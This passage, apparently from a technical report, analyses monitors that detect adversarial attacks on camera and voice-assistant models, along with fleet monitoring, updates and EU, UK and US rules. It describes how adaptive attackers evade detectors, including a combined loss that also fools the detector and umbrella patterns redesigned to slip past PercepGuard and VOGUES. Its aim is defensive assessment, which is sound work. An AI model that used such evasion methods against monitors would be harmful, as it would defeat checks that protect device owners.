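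The rates do not all count the same thing. If 40 people a day walk past a house, a false-alarm rate of 4.9% per person gives about two alarms a day. The same rate per frame gives tens of thousands. A camera that runs at 15 frames a second all day processes:

$$15 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 = 1{,}296{,}000 \text{ frames}$$

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, lower than any in the table, would therefore produce 1,296 false alarms a day.

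The usual remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) justifies this by pointing out that a tracker keeps an object's record through a few missed frames anyway, so very short attacks on detection do no harm. Let *N* be the number of frames in a day, *p* the false-alarm rate per frame, and *r* the chance that one false alarm is followed by another in the next frame. If each unbroken run of at least *k* false frames counts as one alarm, the expected number per day is:

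$$N\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{\,k-1}$$

If errors are independent, *r* equals *p*, and requiring three flagged frames in a row almost eliminates false alarms. But a shadow that confuses the monitor is usually still there a fifteenth of a second later. The table compares independent errors with errors for which *r* is 0.9. The last column assumes that the monitor independently flags 90% of attacked frames.

| Suspicious frames needed in a row | Time needed | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, *r* = 0.9 | Chance of catching an attack that lasts exactly this long |
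|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 1,295 | 130 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.2 s | About one every two years | 105 | 73% |
| 15 | 1 s | Practically none | 30 | 21% |
| 45 | 3 s | Practically none | 1.3 | 0.9% |

When errors cluster, waiting for three frames hardly helps. Waiting for 45 frames reduces the alarms to about one a day, but an intruder may be out of view by then, and the monitor will miss every attack shorter than three seconds. The attack that misled a tracker by shifting a box needed only three altered frames on average.

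A less strict rule catches more attacks. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever it has flagged any 10 of the last 15 frames, it catches 99.8% of one-second attacks under the same assumption, but raises about 50 false alarms a day instead of 30. In practice, attacked frames resemble one another, so the monitor may flag nearly all of an attack's frames or none of them.

A maker can also run the monitor only when something moves in front of the camera. If that happens for 20 minutes a day, the monitor checks 18,000 frames and, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, raises 18 false alarms. But the rate may be higher during those minutes, because that is also when shadows, umbrellas and half-hidden people appear.

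Even at 1.3 false alarms a day, a household attacked once a year would receive about 460 false alarms for each real one.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

The tests so far mostly used attackers who didn't know that a monitor was there. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors of altered pictures and defeated all of them. Their attack adds the detector to the attacker's usual calculation:

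$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\big(\ell_f(x') + \ell_D(x')\big)$$

The first term keeps the altered picture *x'* close to the original *x*. The loss ℓ<sub>*f*</sub> is small when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and ℓ<sub>*D*</sub> is small when the detector raises no alarm. The constant *c* sets the weight of these two losses relative to the first term.

One detector was a second neural network trained to recognise altered pictures. It caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Attackers who took it into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Another detector measured how typical the model's internal values were. On small colour photographs, the altered picture scored as more typical than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attacker had not tried to cause this.

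The best of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested switched off random parts of the model and checked whether its answer stayed the same. To get past it, changes to the colour photographs had to be about five times larger than those needed to fool the model alone, though people still couldn't see them. They considered randomness the most promising direction for defences. They also asked researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even at that rate, an always-on camera recording 15 frames a second would produce 12,960 false alarms a day.

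### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting altered pictures is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector can reject anything suspicious. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector correctly labels a normal picture *x*, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε of it. That detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects a picture and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 of *x*.

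The classifier takes an altered picture *x̂* and runs the detector. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier returns its label. If not, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns that label. The search always succeeds, because the original *x* is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other picture *x'* that the search finds satisfies:

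$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is reliable within ε of *x*, so the label it gives to *x'* is correct.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, if each value can change by up to four steps in either direction, the number of pictures to search has more than 2,900 digits. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by lack of data than by lack of computing power. A claim to have built an excellent detector is therefore also an indirect claim to a breakthrough in classification.

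Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be far better than any known at the time. One detector, for example, was claimed to be 75% accurate against changes of size 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 75% against changes half that size (1.45), but the best known classifier reached only 30%. More likely, the detectors had not been tested against a strong enough attack, and later attacks did break several of them.

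Detection can still be useful under the theorem, since letting a system reject a picture can double the size of the changes it withstands. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the inequality above. For instance, two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size. A second sensor helps in a different way, by giving the system information that a printed pattern may not change.

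### Later tests against monitors for video

Tests on patches and video have nevertheless had similar results. *FlyTrap* used a patterned umbrella to make drones fly too close to the person they were following. PercepGuard raised the alarm in 60.7% of cases at first, but in 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to produce boxes shaped like a person. VOGUES's alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, which was lower than its 66.3% rate for an ordinary umbrella. A threshold that tolerated ordinary umbrellas would probably also let most of these attacks through.

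The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted bounding boxes slightly instead of changing labels, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attack scenes.

Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who knew the defence could evade many patch detectors. One detector, which detects abrupt changes between pixels, failed against smoother patches. PAD resisted attacks well, partly because it uses a large and complex model, but that model also makes it take 30 seconds per picture. A cloud service could run it on a saved clip, but it is too slow for live video.

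A monitor can be worth having even if it does not stop every attacker, because it makes attackers satisfy several conditions at once, some of which conflict. The disguised boat, for example, has to slow down. Patches that look like natural images were harder for most defences to find, but they also did less harm. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, undefended detectors kept an average precision above 70% against two natural-looking kinds of patch, but only 34% against a more conspicuous kind. However, meeting the extra conditions sometimes weakens an attack only slightly. When the umbrella also had to get past VOGUES, its success rate fell from 78.7% to 69.4% against one tracker and rose against another.

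Monitors also catch ordinary faults, and this is the stronger argument for using them. Fog, a dirty lens and an unusual pose do not adapt to the monitor, so its measured performance should be more reliable for these faults than for attacks. Monitors are therefore useful for avoiding catastrophic failure, but they add little to a claim of full security unless they also withstand attackers who adapt to them.

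### What the device does when the alarm fires

A correct alarm protects no one if the response is wrong.

| Response | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Locks, payments and voice assistants | A false alarm can lock the owner out |
| Ask the owner | Rare and clear alarms | The owner may be asleep or ignore the question |
| Fall back to a simpler sensor | Cameras and headsets | The simpler sensor may be easier to fool |
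| Record and continue | Frequent or doubtful alarms | Nobody acts until later |

Blocking suits devices that are about to act. A smart speaker, for example, can refuse to unlock a door when a check that the voice comes from a live person fails. When a camera misses an intruder, there is no action to block, so its maker has to choose among the other three responses.

Asking the owner works only if the question is easy to answer. The device can show a picture and ask "Is someone there?", which is easier for most people to understand than a warning of "Possible adversarial input". People can also miss things. Reifschneider cites a simulation of security-camera monitoring in which two thirds of operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than beginners.

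When the monitor flags the person detector as unreliable, a simpler sensor can keep a basic level of protection. The camera could alert the owner to any movement or use the magnetic switch on the door. The fallback should add a sensor and leave the detector on, because an attacker might trigger the fallback deliberately. Recording the suspected attack and continuing as normal is the least demanding response and keeps evidence for later, but it does not alert anyone.

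A camera could also combine responses, saving a clip after three suspicious frames and notifying the owner after 45. With the clustered errors in the earlier table, this would produce about 105 clips and about one notification a day. At ten seconds each, the clips would total less than 20 minutes of video.

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Someone planning a break-in could hang a patterned cloth opposite the camera or walk past with an umbrella every night for a week beforehand, and the owner may switch the monitor off. If the monitor blocks actions, the false alarms stop the device from working even if the owner leaves the monitor on.

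To make this harder, the device can combine repeated alarms into one message and report a sudden rise in alarms as a separate event. If the owner switches off notifications, the monitor should keep recording and the camera should still send its normal alerts when it detects a person. The app could also turn notifications back on after a day.

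## Monitoring and updating devices after sale

Fleet monitoring means watching many deployed devices together for faults, tampering or attacks. For example, if the monitor in a doorbell camera raises an alarm three nights in a row, the cause could be a spider on the lens, a bad update or a burglar in a patterned coat. One doorbell's pictures may not be enough to tell which, but the manufacturer can compare that doorbell with thousands of others. A company can also use fleet monitoring to learn that a product it has already sold needs repair.

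### What many devices show together

Suppose each camera in a fleet normally reports about 20 people a day, and a faulty update makes the detector miss one in 20. The average falls to 19, but chance alone moves one camera's daily count by four or five, so no owner will notice. Across 10,000 cameras, the daily total falls from 200,000 to 190,000, while chance moves it by only about 450. Rain or a public holiday can move the total much further, but a drop that lasts for weeks will still stand out.

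Monitoring many devices together can also reveal repeated odd inputs, such as the same strange calendar title reaching hundreds of voice-assistant accounts. A device's software has been changed if its files match no version the maker has released. If the number of such devices grows every day, an attack is probably spreading. Comparing account lists across many devices could have exposed the hidden accounts that the operator in the Dahua campaign added.

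Fleet monitoring is much weaker against a single burglar, because one person in an insulated coat lowers the count on just one camera by one, for one night. It therefore works best against attacks that are easy to repeat, such as malicious recordings and messages.

Makers also cannot directly measure how often their detectors fail, because a camera keeps no list of the people it missed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general barrier in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They note that the correct answers needed to check a deployed model are often late, expensive or unavailable. A camera maker has to rely on substitutes, such as the number of people reported, the average score, or the share of alerts that owners mark as wrong.

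Drift, a lasting change in a model's input or performance, also changes these figures. For example, a security camera's input changes when a hedge grows across its view, its infrared LEDs weaken with age, or people put on winter coats.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative-sum test adds up daily shortfalls until they are too large to blame on chance:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu - k - x_t\big)$$

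Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the number of people a camera reports on day *t*, μ is the normal number, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the sum *S<sub>t</sub>* exceeds a limit.

For example, a camera might normally report 20 people a day, and the allowance might be 2 and the limit 10. A normal day subtracts 2 from the sum, which can't go below zero. If the camera starts reporting 14 people a day, each day adds 20 − 2 − 14 = 4. The sum is 4 after the first day, 8 after the second and 12 after the third, when it passes the limit.

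These settings would be too sensitive for a large fleet. When the count varies only by chance around 20, one camera raises a false alarm about once every seven weeks, so a fleet of 100,000 cameras would raise about 2,000 a day. If the limit were raised to 20, the test would detect the drop to 14 on the sixth day instead of the third, and the fleet would still raise roughly 200 false alarms a day. No company can investigate that many one by one, so companies have to look for patterns among them.

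### Why a holiday looks like an attack

The test cannot show why the count fell. If a family goes away and the camera reports 14 people a day instead of 20, the sum passes the limit on the third day, as it would if an attacker had caused the same drop by raising the camera's confidence threshold.

The share of movements in which a camera reports people can help distinguish a failing detector from a family's absence. Suppose the camera normally registers 50 movements a day and reports people in 20 of them, or 40%. With the family away, it might report people in 14 of 35 movements, which is still 40%. A failing detector would report people in 14 of 50, or 28%. The difference is rarely this clear, because cats and passing cars keep moving while the family is away, which lowers the share even when the detector works.

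The maker can also adjust the expected number to match similar cameras nearby:

$$\mu_t = 20 \times \frac{\text{today's average on similar cameras}}{\text{their usual average}}$$

If snow has reduced the other cameras' average count from 20 to 14, the expected count for this camera is also 14. A count of 14 then subtracts 2 from the running sum, which stays at zero because it cannot go lower. If the other cameras still average 20, a count of 14 from this camera stands out, though its owners may be on holiday. The comparison accounts for causes that many homes share, such as snow, but cannot rule out causes specific to one home.

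| Which cameras report fewer people | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| One camera | A holiday, a dirty lens, a moved camera or an attack on that home |
| Most cameras in one area | Weather, a public holiday or a local network failure |
| Cameras with one software version, in many areas | A faulty update |
| Cameras of one model, a growing number each day | A spreading attack or an ageing part |

An attack that affects all similar cameras at once lowers their average too, so the adjusted test misses it. The maker should therefore run the test both with and without the adjustment. An intruder who knows the allowance can also avoid detection by staying within it. For example, a camera that reports 18 people a day adds nothing to the sum, however long this lasts. Someone with full control of the device can send normal counts, unless a protected part of the chip produces them.

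### From a warning to a repair

Suppose a camera maker has just released version 8 of its software. A full cycle of monitoring and repair might run like this:

1. Each camera sends a daily summary with its software version.
2. The maker finds that night-time counts have fallen by 15% on version 8 but not on version 7.
3. Engineers reproduce the drop on their own cameras and trace it to a change in how the software brightens infrared pictures.
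4. They correct the change.
5. They test the new version on the pictures that failed, on ordinary pictures and on flaws they have fixed before, since an old flaw can return, as it did in Wyze's V4 camera.
6. They release it to 1% of cameras, then 10%, then all of them, and compare the counts at each stage.
7. If a stage goes badly, they stop the release and return the affected cameras to the earlier behaviour.

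How many cameras the first stage needs depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share *q* of devices, the chance that it occurs at least once among *n* devices is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a fault affects one camera in 1,000, sending an update to 1,000 cameras in the first stage gives a 63% chance of including at least one affected camera, and sending it to 3,000 gives a 95% chance. If the fault doesn't show in the daily summaries and only one affected owner in 20 reports it, the maker needs about 60,000 cameras in that stage for a 95% chance of hearing about it.

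A slow release leaves devices exposed until they receive the update. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions to find out what the maker fixed. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the maker may have to release the update faster and accept a higher risk that it is faulty.

A secure device should reject software with a lower version number, but this also prevents the maker from undoing an update by simply reinstalling the earlier version. The maker can instead check that the earlier code contains every later security fix, then sign it again under a higher number. After complaints about version 25.0 of the software for Meta's glasses, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Meta offered owners no official or simple way to return to an earlier version.

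### Recordings that nobody asked for

In October 2026, an owner of Ray-Ban Meta glasses reported finding ordinary conversations saved as audio and text in the Meta AI app, although nobody had said "Hey Meta". *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that this happened on three pairs from two generations and began after a recent firmware update. The owner had switched off "Respond without Hey Meta". According to Meta's help page, that setting is on by default and lets wearers ask a follow-up question without the wake phrase.

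Several other owners described similar activations. Android Authority, which published Keverenge's article, had not reproduced the fault and had no evidence that it was widespread. Some requests are designed to work without the wake phrase, such as "pause music" while music is playing, according to Meta's notice on voice services. This would not explain why conversations with other people were saved.

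Meta replied the same day, "This issue has been resolved," and said people could review and delete their voice logs. It did not give a cause, confirm that an update was to blame, or answer Keverenge's question about what happens to sound captured by accident. It also did not say how many people the fault affected, how long it lasted, whether anyone had listened to the recordings, or how the company had checked that its repair worked. A wake-word threshold set too low or software that ignored the owner's setting would fit the reports, but these are guesses, and nothing in the reports points to an attacker.

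Meta's support staff had earlier advised the owner to turn off microphone and camera permissions, delete the voice history and disable automatic updates, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). Deleting the history could have removed evidence of the fault, and disabling updates could have prevented the glasses from receiving a fix. TechRadar's *Meta says it has fixed an issue* reports that turning off voice activation seemed to stop the recordings, though this meant losing the feature.

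Meta has not said whether its own monitoring had found the fault before owners complained. A maker could look for such faults without listening to recordings, by counting activations per hour of wear and the share that lead to a recognisable request. If activations rise and that share falls with a new version, the glasses are probably waking by mistake. An owner discovered this fault through the log in the app, which is a good reason to give owners a record of what their devices have saved.

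Usage counts would be less helpful for detecting a weakness that Meta fixed in August. Its glasses refuse to start filming when something covers the recording light, but they used to check the light only at the start, so wearers could begin filming and then cover it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*). Recordings made this way might look normal in summary figures, so a maker is more likely to hear about such tricks from owners and researchers.

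### Evidence from people's homes

Engineers need video to find out why a camera missed someone, and recordings of what people said at home to find out why a speaker woke by mistake. Collecting this evidence can also do harm. According to TechSpot, contractors in Nairobi said in March 2026 that footage they had reviewed from Meta's glasses showed people using the bathroom, getting dressed or having sex.

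Less detailed data can also be revealing. If a camera's count falls to zero for a week, the house may be empty. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents showing that the times and details of someone's activity can help identify them even when a log doesn't name them.

| Method | What leaves the home | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device summaries | Counts, average scores and software versions | Finding falling rates, faulty updates and changed files | They rarely show the cause |
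| Opt-in samples | Chosen clips or recordings | Finding the cause | Few homes take part, and visitors may not have agreed |
| Federated learning | Changes to a model's weights | Improving the model without collecting footage | Hijacked devices can send harmful changes |

Summaries are the best choice for routine monitoring, and random noise can make them more private. Suppose each camera adds a random number to its daily count, positive or negative, with a typical size of 20. One report then says little about one home. Over *n* cameras, the noise mostly cancels out:

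$$\text{error in the fleet average} \approx \frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 10,000 cameras, the error in the average is about 0.2, small enough to detect a drop from 20 to 19. The protection weakens when the same home reports every day. Over a week, the error in one home's average is less than eight, so a drop from 20 to zero would probably show. Noise would spoil the cumulative-sum test for a single camera, but the camera can run that test itself on the exact counts.

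Opt-in samples are well suited to investigating a warning. The maker can ask a few hundred owners of affected cameras for one clip each and delete the clips afterwards. The owners who agree may not be representative. Participants in the NIST workshops expected that users would ignore automated requests for feedback, or that only unhappy users would answer. Owners can also easily report a false alert about a cat, but they usually don't know when the camera has missed a person.

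In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back the new weights *w<sub>i</sub>*. The maker combines them, giving more weight to devices with more examples *n<sub>i</sub>*:

$$w = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i \qquad \text{where } n = \sum_i n_i$$

The footage stays at home, but the weight changes each device sends can reveal something about it. Encryption can hide the individual changes and show the maker only their total, though this also makes false changes harder to find. Unless the maker limits the size of each change, an attacker who controls 1% of the devices can match the influence of all the others by sending changes 100 times as large as normal. Many cheap chips cannot train a model, and even a camera that can train one has no correct labels for the people it failed to detect.

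A simpler option is to send a new model to some cameras, run it alongside the old one and report back only how often the two disagree. This suits the testing stage because it shows how the new model behaves in real gardens before anyone relies on it. The cameras need enough computing power to run both models.

### Devices that updates do not reach

A camera that is offline sends no summaries and receives no fixes, so a fleet can look more secure than it is. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 cameras, 70,000 of them still connect, and a fix reaches 95% of those. The maker's figures show 95% coverage, although 33,500 of the cameras it sold lack the fix. Some of those have been put away or thrown out, but the maker can't tell how many are still in use.

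Taking a camera off the internet protects it from remote attacks, but not from printed patterns. The worst case is an internet-exposed camera that never gets updates, because old login flaws like those exploited in the Dahua campaign stay unpatched.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will address part of this problem when most of its rules take effect on 11 December 2027. The Act (official text on EUR-Lex) requires makers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where automatic security updates are applicable, makers must switch them on by default and let owners opt out. They must also tell buyers, at the time of sale, the date support will end. Where feasible, they must keep security updates separate from new features, so that owners can decline a new feature and still get security fixes.

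Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, five years of support is a minimum, not the standard period, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A camera may well last longer. Once support ends, the maker no longer has to repair flaws but must still report any that attackers exploit, according to Addleshaw Goddard, also a law firm. The maker could also use the last update to switch off remote access and voice-controlled unlocking while leaving local recording on. This would lower the risk of a takeover, but owners would lose functions they paid for.

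### Legal duties in December 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The deadlines run from the time the maker becomes aware:

- Within 24 hours, an early warning.
- Within 72 hours, a fuller notification.
- Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, a final report on an exploited vulnerability. For a severe incident, the limit is one month after the fuller notification.

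Makers send reports through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the platform. Makers must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the Act's other rules take effect, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

A maker counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations* points out that the Act does not require makers to use any particular method to become aware, such as collecting data from devices. A company that does little monitoring may therefore find few problems it has to report. From December 2027, the Act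 will require regular security tests. Products will also have to record relevant internal activity, though users will be able to opt out of this, and use only the data they need for their purpose.

The fault in Meta's glasses might have qualified as a severe incident, because the Act includes events that harm a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. The maker has to state whether it suspects a malicious act, so an incident can apparently count even if nobody acted maliciously. Meta did not mention a report to the authorities in its public statement.

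The EU AI Act has a separate duty called post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems to find any need for immediate correction, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The duty covers only high-risk AI, which probably excludes a camera that only detects people but might include one that recognises faces at a distance.

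An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans instead of the binding template required by the original law, according to FPF (2026).

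The dates for monitoring itself are less clear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists monitoring and incident reporting for AI in regulated products as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is hard to see who would have to comply yet.

In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has set rules for consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires companies to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but it does not set how long that period must be. The password rule addresses the most common attack route in the Dahua campaign, but the Act has no equivalent of the EU's 24-hour warning.

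The US Cyber Trust Mark is a label for connected consumer devices that meet security standards. It is voluntary, so a company can sell a camera in the US without it. The Federal Communications Commission approved the programme in March 2024. Its lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the label.

### Is a fooled model a vulnerability?

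None of these rules gives a simple answer for a detector that misses someone in a patterned coat.

| Rules | Flaw in the software | Fooled model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Covered | Not named, and open to argument |
| EU AI Act | Covered for high-risk systems | Named, but only for high-risk systems |
| UK product security law | Covered through passwords, flaw reports and update periods | Not addressed |
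| US Cyber Trust Mark | Covered by a voluntary label | No specific requirement |

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A broad reading could include a detector's weakness to a printed pattern, but the Act's requirements mostly concern access, data, software and updates, and it leaves the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI to the AI Act. There is a stronger case that the Cyber Resilience Act covers prompt injection, because it requires products to protect commands against manipulation that the user has not authorised. A calendar invitation that makes an assistant open a window fits that description fairly well.

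The AI Act's cybersecurity article explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A high-risk product can meet that article's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, provided its maker shows the level of protection that the AI Act requires. This supports the broader reading of "vulnerability", but doesn't settle whether that reading applies to an ordinary doorbell. A detector that fails in fog fits either definition even less well, because nobody has attacked it.

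NIST's report is not binding and focuses on generative AI, but it treats monitoring for attacks and for ordinary failures as one task. Its six categories of monitoring include checking whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure against attacks and misuse. One workshop participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and said this was still unclear.

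A camera maker in the EU has 24 hours to send a warning once it learns that burglars are getting into its cameras through a login flaw. But if it learns that burglars are wearing a coat its detector misses, it first has to decide whether the coat exploits a vulnerability.
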